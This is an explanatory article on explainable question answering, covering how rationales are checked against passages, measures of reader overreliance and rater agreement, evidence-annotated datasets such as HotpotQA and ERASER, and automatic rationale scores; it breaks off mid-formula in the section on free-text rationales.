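# Explainable question answering: the benchmarks and how people check rationales against passages

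## What it means to check a rationale against a passage

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing in which a computer system answers questions asked in ordinary language. Many systems draw their answers from text, either a document the user supplies or relevant pieces the system finds in a large collection such as Wikipedia. Because these systems make mistakes, many also give a reason for their answer, called the rationale, which a person can compare with the source text, called the passage.

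*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on catching a system's errors. In one example, someone asks how many teams are in baseball's National League. The system answers 30 and shows a sentence from the Wikipedia article on Major League Baseball, which states that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. The sentence is genuine, comes from the right article and bears directly on the question. It refutes the system's answer, but it still misled many participants.

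### The forms a rationale takes

The National League sentence is an extractive rationale because the system took it word for word from the passage. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) call this type a highlight in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human-written or human-marked explanations. They list three criteria that researchers apply to highlights: a highlight should be compact, sufficient to stand in for the full text, and, on a stricter view, comprehensive, including all the relevant evidence. Cutting the National League sentence off before "with 15 teams in each league" would make it more compact but would remove the only words that answer the question.

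A quotation includes an excerpt from the source in the answer, while a citation only points to the source. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers on language models and found that 75% used citations and 13% used quotations. The evidence was a whole document in 43% of the papers, a paragraph in 40%, and a sentence in only 12%, so readers checking a citation usually have to find the relevant line themselves.

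Free-text rationales are written in the system's or annotator's own words. In one of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples, a race dog is running on a track, and the question is whether it could be running around its yard. The explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. This is sensible, but it relies on outside knowledge, so a reader can't check it against the passage.

Structured explanations break the link between question and passage into parts. In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) used three: a sentence that implies the answer, the phrases in the question and sentence that refer to the same thing, and the pattern by which the answer follows once those phrases are matched. For the question of who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, the sentence describes a film "written and directed by" Hayao Miyazaki, the two mentions of the title match, and whoever wrote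 and directed a film wrote it. The matching step would also expose the baseball error, since the question names one league and the 30 teams belong to two. But the format requires a single sentence that implies the answer, and Lamm and colleagues could not give such an explanation for 23% of the correctly answered questions they annotated. Some questions need several pieces of text. In *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2020) give the example of a question about when a wrestler's father was born, where one sentence identifies the father and another gives the date.

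### Plausible, faithful, checkable, useful

A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not the answer is right. It is faithful if it reflects what led the system to its answer. It is checkable if a reader can use it to find out, with reasonable effort, whether the answer is right. It is useful if it improves what the reader does, for instance by helping them reject a wrong answer.

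The baseball sentence was plausible to the people it misled. It was also checkable, because the number 15 was visible, but it was not useful to anyone who accepted 30 because of it. Its faithfulness is harder to judge, because the system extracted "30" from that text but nothing on the screen showed why it returned 30 rather than 15.

Small changes to the case separate the properties further. Suppose the reader is a baseball fan who already knows the answer, and the system produced 30 from its training and attached the sentence afterwards. The rationale then convinces nobody, doesn't change what the fan does and misrepresents where the answer came from, but it is still fully checkable. In González and colleagues' experiment, one rationale was plausible but not checkable. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and showed a sentence about the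 saint's birth name, nationality and religious order, which can't settle whether the answer is right.

A rationale can also be faithful without helping anyone check the answer. The weights of a large linear model accurately describe how it reached a prediction, but Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that no one could feasibly verify an answer from them. Other rationales are useful without being faithful or convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. A highlighted comma is neither convincing nor faithful, and it contains no evidence about the answer, but users would still do better with this system because they would learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation.

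Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from the example that a rationale's faithfulness should not be judged by how well people perform with it or by what they think of it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. If the model used the document, the citation is faithful. If the model had the answer from training and then looked for a matching document, they call the citation post-rationalized. The user sees the same answer and citation in both cases, so reading them does not reveal whether the citation is faithful.

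Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether citations were faithful by planting words from a model's answer in another passage. In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the question again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. On a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia passages, the citations for 52 of 371 claims (14%) moved to the passage with the planted words. The rates were 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based sets and 2.9% on web text. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported up to 57%, but they counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, and Khan and Bhuyan found that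 those words reappear in 60–74% of answers even without planting. Khan and Bhuyan used small models, with about seven billion parameters, so their rates may not carry over to large commercial systems. Researchers can test faithfulness only indirectly, and the tests do not always agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem.

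Fok and Weld argue that when a person is deciding whether to accept a single answer, a rationale's faithfulness matters less than whether the person can use it to check the answer. They think rationales improve decisions only to the extent that they allow this. They compare the ideal case to a maze, where finding a route is slow but following one already drawn is quick. Factual questions with a trusted source come close to this ideal. It is harder to check whether a film review is positive, because highlighted praise does not show what the rest of the review says. Of the 29 earlier results in their table, five involved rationales that allow verification, and only in those five did rationales clearly help people and system together do better than either alone. However, Fok and Weld decided which rationales counted as verifiable after the results were published. The baseball case also shows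 that people may not verify an answer even when they can.

### The steps of a check

A reader who does verify has several things to get right, and an error at any of them can undo the rest.

1. Understand the claim. "30" is not a claim until the question turns it into "the National League has 30 teams". Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, made this a separate stage of their protocol for human raters. In a conversation about George Harrison, "he was 25 years old" has to become "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released" before anyone can compare it with a source. They hid the source at this stage, since raters who can see it may repair a vague statement without noticing.

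2. Find the relevant text. A highlighted sentence makes this almost free, whereas a citation to a long article may make it the most expensive part of the check. The cost responds to design. In *HANSEL* (2026), a study of people verifying the answers of web-browsing agents, participants with interactive evidence reached correct verdicts faster and with less reported effort. Without it, some of them repeated the agent's sorting and filtering by hand.

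3. Read enough context. One of Lamm and colleagues' passages contains the sentence "Its official capacity is 107,601", which answers a question about the University of Michigan's stadium only for someone who has read what "its" refers to. In the baseball case the necessary context comes after the tempting number, at the end of the same sentence.

4. Decide whether the text supports the claim. Support holds when the passage, read in context, shows the claim to be true. Rashkin and colleagues' test is to put "according to the passage" in front of the claim and ask whether the result is accurate. "According to the passage, the National League has 30 teams" fails. Other cases are less clear. If a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, does it support the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes? The sum is right, but the reader must do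 it, and must also know that these three films make up the trilogy. The test takes the source on trust, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the source's own reliability to a separate assessment.

5. Decide whether anything is missing. Under the same protocol an output fails if any part of it lacks support or if it omits important context. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. It has citations for the word "novel" and for the title, and none for "three months", which is the only thing the user asked. A reader's own knowledge can hide such a gap. When González and colleagues' system answered "femur" to a question about where the longest bone in the body is, its evidence identified the femur as the thigh bone and contained nothing about length. People who already believed that the femur is the longest bone could supply the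 missing fact themselves.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Error detection is a reader's ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The obvious measure is the percentage of correct decisions, but it doesn't show whether a reader's mistakes come from accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. Suppose a system gives three readers the same 100 answers, 70 of which are right.

| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
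|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 of 70 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 70% |
| Distrusts the system | 49 of 70 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 70% |
| Checks well | 63 of 70 (90%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 84% |

The reader who accepts everything scores 70% and catches no errors. The distrustful reader gets the same score by catching 21 errors and rejecting 21 right answers. Telling these readers apart requires reporting separately how often each accepts right answers and how often each accepts wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, similarly notes that people who follow all of an accurate system's advice will perform well, but are complying rather than judging. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise requires tests to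 measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

Overall accuracy also depends on how many wrong answers the experimenter includes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), where participants judged facts that an AI system had extracted from science news, 30% of the answers were wrong on average. González and colleagues set the share at 50%. A participant who accepted every answer would score about 70% in the first study and 50% in the second. Lamm and colleagues told their raters that the system was wrong about half of the time, but the raters still marked roughly 71% of the answers as correct.

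Studies define overreliance differently, so comparing their figures requires checking the denominators. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several criteria, including an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy and a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, defines overreliance as switching from an initially correct answer to a wrong AI answer. Teams did this in 1.7% of the cases where they started out correct. The figure doesn't measure how often teams without an answer of their own accepted a wrong one.

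Fok and Weld object to ever judging a user's reliance on a system by whether the system's answer was right. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and the user is right 60% of the time, accepting the system's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. The objection has force when the user cannot tell whether the answer is right, but it is weaker when the user can find the answer in the passage on the screen.

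### Agreement between raters, and Cohen's kappa

Many studies rely on raters, people who label outputs by a written protocol, and need to show that the labels do not depend on who gave them. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two people who both say "supported" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck. The formula, set out in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, is

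κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label.

Suppose two raters each label 75% of items "supported" and agree on 82% of items. By chance, they would both say "supported" on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of items and "not supported" on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so P_e is 62.5%. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.52, which means their agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

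Correcting agreement for chance is just as necessary with model judges, the language models or classifiers that now often replace human raters. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 of them on MT-Bench, a benchmark for judging chatbot answers. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.51.

Kappa can be low when one label dominates, even if raters rarely differ. If both raters say "supported" 95% of the time and agree on 92% of items, kappa is only 0.16. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside it. No measure of agreement shows that the raters are right, because two hurried people may both stop reading at "30 teams play in the National League" and make the same mistake.

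### Kinds of study

Researchers have judged rationales in five main ways, and the baseball sentence would fare differently under each. One way is to automatically compare the system's rationale with gold evidence, the sentences that people have marked in a dataset as justifying the correct answer. An annotator would mark the baseball sentence as evidence that the league has 15 teams, so the rationale would get full marks even though the system's answer is wrong. This kind of score shows whether a system finds the right text, and it is easy to repeat for thousands of questions.

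Human raters judge whether the passage supports the answer. A careful rater would say that it does not, but raters are instructed and paid to check. Controlled experiments measure how people behave when they see different rationales for the same answers, which is how González and colleagues found that the sentence misled people. However, participants are given the evidence and know that their task is to judge it. To find out whether people who ask a search engine or chatbot about the National League would open the article at all, researchers have to observe deployed systems.

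## Question-answering datasets with annotated evidence

Researchers use gold evidence, the text people marked as justifying each correct answer, to train systems to give rationales and to test those rationales. In WikiQA (2015), the earliest dataset that Thayaparan and colleagues list, the evidence is a single sentence. Later datasets record several sentences, the steps that connect them, links between individual phrases, or an explanation in the annotator's own words. These richer formats allow more detailed tests but give annotators more to disagree about.

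### Supporting sentences in HotpotQA

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions meant to require two Wikipedia articles. They started from pairs of articles in which the opening paragraph of one links to the other. To find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, for instance, a reader has to identify him as Thom Yorke and then find Yorke's date of birth. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two opening paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, answered it and marked the sentences they had used. Some questions instead compare two subjects from the same list, such as two basketball players.

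One worker wrote a question asking for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The article on Mother Love Bone reports that Andrew Wood died days before the album was due. The article on *Return to Olympus*, the only album by the band Malfunkshun, names Wood as that band's lead singer, so the answer is Malfunkshun. The worker marked five of the eight sentences. One of the five describes Mother Love Bone as an American rock band that formed in Seattle in 1987, and another worker could reasonably have left it out.

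Such differences were common. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers answer 1,000 of the questions and mark the evidence, then compared the original worker with whichever of the others came closest. Both the answer and the evidence sentences matched exactly in only 52.3% of cases. The workers agreed less on the evidence than on the answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing evidence may be more subjective.

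*A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021) reports that 70.4% of the training questions have exactly two sentences marked as supporting evidence, and that 60.0% of all supporting sentences are the first sentence of their passage. A system that had found the right two articles could therefore recover much of the gold evidence by highlighting the first sentence of each, without using the question.

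Not all HotpotQA questions need two articles. Yang and colleagues checked 100 questions from the development and test sets and judged that 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs and 2% had no answer. Later work found a larger problem, and *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) cites four studies of artifacts that let models answer HotpotQA questions without combining evidence. When one paragraph is enough, the sentences marked in both record how the worker reached the answer, but a reader could check it with fewer sentences. HotpotQA is still used, for example in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026).

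### Reasoning chains

In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried to record how supporting sentences fit together, which a list of the sentences does not show. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 192,606 questions. One asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The supporting sentences give the 6th Earl as his father and the 5th Earl as the 6th Earl's father. The dataset also stores each link as a triple, such as "7th Earl, father, 6th Earl", and a system has to produce the triples as well as identify the sentences.

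A program marked the evidence in this dataset. Ho and colleagues generated the questions from Wikidata, a database of facts connected to Wikipedia, using templates and 28 logical rules such as "a father's father is a grandfather". To find the supporting sentence for a fact, their program took the first sentence in the article that mentioned the right name, but that sentence may not support the fact. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the spouse of Rakel Dink, but the first sentence with his name describes her as the head of the Hrant Dink Foundation, which doesn't show that they were married. Ho and colleagues filtered out as many such cases as they could, but still found a mismatch in eight of the 100 training questions they then checked by hand.

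Ho and colleagues also gave 100 test questions to graduate students, with three students answering each question. The sentences the students chose overlapped closely with the generated evidence, averaging an F1 of 92.6 (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missing and surplus items). However, the students reproduced the exact set of triples only 57.7% of the time. Ho and colleagues suspect that names were the main reason, since Wikidata often has several names for one person and the dataset accepts only one. If so, part of the measured disagreement doesn't reflect differences in reasoning.

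MuSiQue (Trivedi et al., 2022) builds each question by joining two to four existing questions that each need one fact, so the reasoning steps are known before the longer question is written. It mixes the paragraphs that contain the facts with irrelevant ones to make it harder to reach the answer by a shortcut.

StrategyQA (2021) has 2,780 yes/no questions whose wording, unlike that of the datasets above, doesn't reveal most of the steps needed to answer them. Its best-known example is "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" One way to answer it is to ask when Aristotle lived, when the laptop was invented and whether the first date is later than the second. Annotators wrote out these smaller questions, called a decomposition, and matched them with Wikipedia paragraphs where they could. Each of the two dates can have a supporting paragraph, but the reader has to compare them. Another annotator might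 have asked whether ancient Greece had electricity and reached the same answer from different evidence.

### QED on one example

Lamm and colleagues designed QED, a format that also records how the question's wording connects with the passage's. They applied it to 8,991 examples from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. For one search, "how many seats in university of michigan stadium", the passage describes Michigan Stadium as the largest in the United States and then gives its capacity.

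1. Choose a sentence. The annotator picks "Its official capacity is 107,601". The chosen sentence has to answer the question by itself once the reader knows what words such as "its" stand for.

2. Mark the answer, which here is 107,601. If the answer were a pronoun, as in "She won Wimbledon in 2019", the annotator would also mark the name it stands for earlier in the passage.

3. Match the phrases that refer to the same thing. The annotator links "university of michigan stadium" in the question to "Its" in the sentence.

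4. Check entailment, that is, whether the sentence pattern answers the question pattern. A program replaces the linked phrases with X, which leaves "how many seats in X" and "X's official capacity is ANSWER". The annotator has in effect already judged that the second answers the first, by choosing the sentence. Writing the pattern out lets someone else check that judgement, and here it exposes an assumption, because a stadium's capacity can include standing room.

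Word search would rarely be enough for the third step, because only 12% of a sample of 100 linked pairs used the same words in the question and the passage. Sometimes the relevant sentence has no matching phrase. For example, one question asks who won season 11 of *America's Got Talent*. In the relevant sentence, Grace VanderWaal "was announced as the winner", and the annotator has to record the missing words, "of America's Got Talent season 11".

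The annotators rejected about 10% of the examples because the passage had no valid short answer. Of the questions with a valid answer, 77% fit the single-sentence form. A typical question that does not fit is where *And Then There Were None* was filmed, because the passage names beaches in Cornwall, a house near London and a park in Hertfordshire, each in a different sentence.

Three of the paper's authors did all the annotation. On 100 examples that all three labelled, pairs of annotators agreed 73.9% of the time on whether an example had a valid answer and fit the form. One of them read the single-sentence rule more strictly than the others. If these examples had the same mix of labels as the rest of the development set, chance agreement would be about 60% and Cohen's kappa roughly 0.35. When two annotators both accepted an example, they agreed much better on the details, with an F1 of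 88.4 for identifying the phrases and 84.1 for linking them. So even the people who designed the scheme found it harder to decide whether one sentence was enough than to explain a sentence they had both accepted. Annotators without their training might do worse on both.

### The ERASER collection

By 2019 researchers had marked evidence in many datasets, but in different formats and with different measures. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven of them into a common format. Only some involve question answering in the ordinary sense, while the others involve classifying a film review, testing a claim or deciding how two sentences relate. For all but one of the seven, DeYoung and colleagues measured how well people agreed on which words belong to the rationale.

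| Dataset | What the system decides | Items | Basis of the agreement figure | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a treatment had an effect, from a full trial report | 9,889 | One medical professional per document | Not measured |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question, from a Wikipedia article | About 10,700 | 3 annotators, 199 documents | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive | 2,000 | 2 annotators, 96 documents | 0.71 |
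| FEVER | Whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim | 110,190 | 2 annotators, 24 documents | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer is true, from several sentences | 32,091 | 2 annotators, 99 documents | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | The answer to a multiple-choice commonsense question | 10,917 | 2 annotators, 100 questions | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 568,939 | 3 annotators, 9,807 pairs | 0.74 |

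These kappas are good by usual standards, but some are weaker evidence than they look. FEVER's 0.85 comes from only 24 documents. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority that included the annotator's own marks, so the figures probably overstate how well two people would agree. Agreement also varied widely from item to item; for CoS-E, the standard deviation was 0.31, half the average.

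DeYoung and colleagues stress that a rationale only has to be sufficient, so annotators can stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer. A system that highlights a different but equally good sentence then looks wrong, so they paid people to mark all the evidence in some documents. In the film reviews, the original annotators had marked about 7% of the text in the validation set, while the exhaustive marks covered 19%. For the trial reports, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. If the documents chosen for the second round were typical, the original annotators had left out roughly 60% to 70% of the usable evidence.

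Exhaustive marking is expensive. The medical professionals took 31 minutes per trial report, at about $13 each. The BoolQ workers took 21 minutes per article on average and received $1.50, a little over $4 an hour. DeYoung and colleagues had not expected the task to take so long and describe the low rate as unintended.

### What the annotators were told

The seven datasets also differ in the instructions given to annotators. In Movie Reviews, annotators marked spans of text of any length. For CoS-E, they saw a question with its correct answer, highlighted the words in the question that justified the answer, and then wrote an explanation based on those words. The e-SNLI rules depended on the label, so the position of the highlights partly gives the label away. Annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence if the second followed from it, at least one word in each if the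 two contradicted each other, and words only in the second sentence if neither was the case.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, found no full account of how any of the seven ERASER datasets was annotated. DeYoung and colleagues, who collected new annotations for BoolQ, Movie Reviews and Evidence Inference, described the workers and their pay but not the instructions. The original papers for the other four datasets included the instructions but not the workers' qualifications or pay.

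To find out whether such details matter, Chiang and Lee ran their own annotation on Mechanical Turk, with 100 questions from CoS-E and 100 short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. They first varied the approval rate that workers needed on earlier tasks. With a threshold of 80%, 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no words marked, although the instructions warned that the researchers would reject these. With a threshold of 95%, only about 1.7% had none, but some workers marked just the first word or picked words apparently at random. Chiang and Lee eventually selected reliable workers by hand.

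They then gave the selected workers seven versions of the instructions. Workers marked 43% of the words in the CoS-E questions when asked for words "critical for predicting" the answer, and 20% when asked for words whose removal would lower their confidence in it. For the film reviews, this more precise wording also produced the best agreement between workers, whereas showing them sample annotations did not help. The instructions also affected how good a system's rationales appeared. One common method for finding the words that matter to a model scored 0.47 for agreement with people under the removal instruction and 0.34 when the sample annotations had encouraged longer highlights.

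Most of the agreement results for the film reviews did not hold for CoS-E, where workers generally agreed more. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the CoS-E questions are shorter and people share more common sense than taste in films. They did not test any dataset in which people pick sentences from a long passage, so the size of the effect there is unknown. A kappa of 0.62 on CoS-E depends on the instructions as well as the questions, so it can't be compared directly with the same figure for BoolQ.

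### Explanations in the annotator's own words

Another weakness of CoS-E's highlights is that the dataset has no passages, so annotators can highlight only the question. One question asks what you are likely experiencing if you are attending school and falling asleep, and the answer is boredom. Highlighting "attending school" and "falling asleep" identifies what the question is about but doesn't show that boredom is a better answer than malaria, another of the options. The written explanation has to show that, and DeYoung and colleagues did not include the written explanations in ERASER.

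CoS-E workers answered the question "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" They justified an answer they had been given, whereas HotpotQA workers marked the evidence they had used themselves. The CoS-E task did not require workers to explain why the other options were wrong. ECQA (2021) includes such explanations for about 11,000 questions from the same source. Its annotators listed facts for the correct option and against each of the others, then combined them into a short paragraph. Later experiments have compared how much the two sets of explanations help people.

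Neither dataset has passages to check explanations against, so they show what people consider a good explanation of a right answer. They are better suited to studying whether an explanation is plausible than whether a passage supports it.

### Steps that a reader can inspect

Interest in annotated steps grew once language models began writing out their reasoning before answering. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built OmanicBench, a set of 967 questions that each take four steps. One asks which political party, in the country of the author of *Candida*, was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a committee of 3 from 7 people. The steps are:

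1. The author of *Candida* is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw's country of citizenship is Ireland.
3. There are 35 possible committees.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, in 1933, is Fine Gael.

Gu and colleagues made the questions by taking two-step questions from MuSiQue, looking up related facts in Wikidata and having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write the additional steps. They discarded any question that at least two of four small models could answer. Ten trained students then spent about 300 hours reviewing 1,172 candidates. They checked each intermediate answer against Wikipedia, repeated the arithmetic and corrected or removed faulty items. On average, the students gave 4.62 out of 5 for the accuracy of the individual steps and 4.18 for how well the questions avoided giving away the answer. Gu and colleagues did not report how closely the reviewers agreed, so it is hard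 to know how far the scores depend on who gave them.

Gu and colleagues present OmanicBench as filling a gap and classify MuSiQue as having no explicit chain of steps. The classification seems too harsh, since they built their own questions from MuSiQue's one-step components. They added longer chains, arithmetic and a record of which steps depend on which others.

The annotated steps in OmanicBench make it possible to find where a model goes wrong. GPT-5.4, a model from earlier in 2026, chose the right option for 70.8% of the full questions when it reasoned step by step. On the separate steps, with the correct earlier answers supplied, it scored between 92% and 96% on the first three and 79.6% on the last. When several models answered without written reasoning, their average accuracy was only about 60% on full questions whose four steps they could all answer separately, so knowing the facts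 was evidently not enough. However, the annotated steps are questions with short answers, and a model may write out its reasoning differently, making claims that no annotator has checked.

### From evidence to faults

Gold evidence is marked before any system answers the question, so researchers can compare every new system with the same sentences. This comparison doesn't require anyone to read what the system wrote. Suppose a model correctly answers the question about the Earl of Exeter's grandfather and cites the two supporting sentences, but also says that the 6th Earl inherited the title in 1721. The passage gives that date for the 7th Earl. The comparison misses this error because the answer and the cited sentences both match the dataset.

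In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label statements written by the models themselves. They gave ten models questions together with the documents needed to answer them, and asked for step-by-step reasoning with citations. Two of the four source datasets were MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the other two came from logic exams. Annotators judged whether the documents state or imply each step. Pham and colleagues call a step that meets this test "context-faithful", but the property they describe is support, since a supported step may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

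Each faulty step also received one of eight error types. Four concern the use of facts:

- a claim with no basis in the documents
- a claim that contradicts them
- a detail attached to the wrong person or thing, as with the date of 1721
- a claim that information is missing when it is there

The other four are errors of inference, such as reversing cause and effect or drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow. Pham and colleagues derived all eight types from a language model's criticisms of reasoning steps. They let the model criticise freely, grouped more than 30,000 of its criticisms by similarity into 138 clusters, and merged those by hand. Repeating the process with a different model produced the same eight types, although some were more frequent with one model than with the other.

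The human-labelled part contains 437 pieces of reasoning with 2,044 steps. Four annotators worked in pairs, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Before this adjudication, kappa was 0.82 for whether a step was supported and 0.75 for the type of error. Both are higher than most of the ERASER figures. One likely reason is that judging a given statement involves only two options, while looking for evidence involves choosing among many sentences. The annotators could also first set aside reasoning they considered unsuitable for the task, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

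Among the pieces of reasoning with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer, so a test that checks only answers would have passed them. Pham and colleagues deliberately picked reasoning on which three model judges had disagreed, so this figure can't be taken as the rate for ordinary use. Neither can the share of unsupported steps, which was 44% for MuSiQue and 49% for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

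Unlike marked evidence, fault labels become outdated as new models appear. HotpotQA's marked sentences are as usable for a model released this month as they were in 2018, but GRACE's labels apply to sentences written by ten particular models. Newer models make different mistakes, and Pham and colleagues expect the benchmark to need periodic updates. They also released 6,915 more pieces of reasoning for training, labelled by model judges that largely agreed with one another. Those labels are cheaper, but they can't reveal errors that all the judges miss.

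### What gold evidence cannot show

In most of these datasets, the gold evidence is one justification for the correct answer that a single annotator or program marked as sufficient. Other justifications may be just as good, as the exhaustive marking of film reviews showed. The datasets also often omit cases in which the text doesn't settle the answer, although a reader who checks answers will sometimes face such cases and have to recognise them. FEVER originally had a third label for claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes, but DeYoung and colleagues removed it when they built ERASER.

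Gold evidence also doesn't show how readers treat a wrong answer. In the Mother Love Bone example, the article on *Return to Olympus* mentions that Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam compiled the songs. Suppose a system answers "Pearl Jam" and highlights that sentence. The dataset shows that the answer is wrong and that the worker did not mark the sentence, but not how many people would accept "Pearl Jam" after reading the highlighted sentence, or whether they would have noticed the mistake if the system had highlighted the five sentences the worker marked instead. GRACE's labels don't show this either, because they come from trained annotators who checked every step for errors.

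## Automatic scores for rationales and what they miss

Researchers usually rank systems' rationales with programs instead of human readers. Some programs compare the rationale with gold evidence. Others delete text and measure how the system's answer changes. Still others train a second model to estimate how much a written explanation reveals about the answer.

### Overlap with gold evidence

Suppose annotators marked sentences 2 and 7 of a passage as gold evidence, and a system highlights sentences 2, 3 and 7. Precision is the share of the system's sentences that are gold, here 2/3. Recall is the share of the gold sentences that the system found, here 1. F1 combines them:

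F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 1 / 1.667 = 0.8

Exact match is stricter. It gives 1 for an identical set of sentences and 0 for any other, so this system gets 0.

HotpotQA also scores the answer by the words it shares with the gold answer. If the gold answer is "Firth of Clyde" and the system returns "Firth of Clyde, Scotland", three of its four words match, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 1. For the joint score, Yang and colleagues multiply the answer's precision by that of the highlighted sentences, do the same for recall, and compute F1 from the products. With a sentence precision of 0.667 and a sentence recall of 1, joint precision is 0.75 × 0.667 = 0.5, joint recall is 1, and joint F1 is 0.67. If the answer shares no words with the gold answer, joint F1 is 0 no matter how good the highlighted sentences are.

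The HotpotQA leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, averaged over questions. Yang and colleagues' model scored 41.4 out of 100 in 2018, and crowd workers scored 82.6 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Joint F1 scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Compiled Memory* (2026), for instance, defines joint F1 as the product of the two F1 scores, which would be 0.69 in the example above.

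For rationales made of words or phrases, DeYoung and colleagues considered exact match too harsh, because one extra word prevents a match but rarely changes the meaning. In ERASER, they divide the number of words two spans share by the number of words in at least one of them, and count a match if the result is above 0.5. This can be too lenient. If the sentence about baseball's two leagues has 20 words and a system leaves out the last six, which contain the answer, the overlap is 14/20, or 0.7, which still counts as a match.

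### Erasing the rationale

Erasure scores use the model's behaviour instead of gold evidence. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 when it reads the full text, 0.30 when the rationale is removed, and 0.85 when it reads only the rationale.

- Comprehensiveness is the fall when the rationale is removed: 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept: 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Lower is better.

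Both scores are meant to measure faithfulness rather than plausibility.

Overlap and erasure can therefore favour different methods. DeYoung and colleagues compared ways of finding the words that mattered to a model classifying film reviews. These included attention weights, which the model computes internally for each word, and LIME, which alters the input repeatedly and records the effect. Attention weights agreed better with the words people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random weights. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more. Comprehensiveness, which measures this drop, was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random words.

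### Scoring free-text rationales

Two good explanations may share few words, so word overlap is a poor measure of a free-text rationale's quality. Several scores instead measure how much a rationale helps a model predict the answer. The simplest, Rationale Quality (RQ), is the gain in a model's accuracy when it receives the rationale along with the question.

RQ has an obvious weakness. Take the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", with the answer "refrigerator". The rationale "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" makes the answer easy to predict but explains nothing. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, call such a rationale vacuous and use it as a baseline. They train one model to predict the answer from the vacuous sentence alone and another to predict it from the same sentence plus the rationale under test. The score is the difference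 in log probability:

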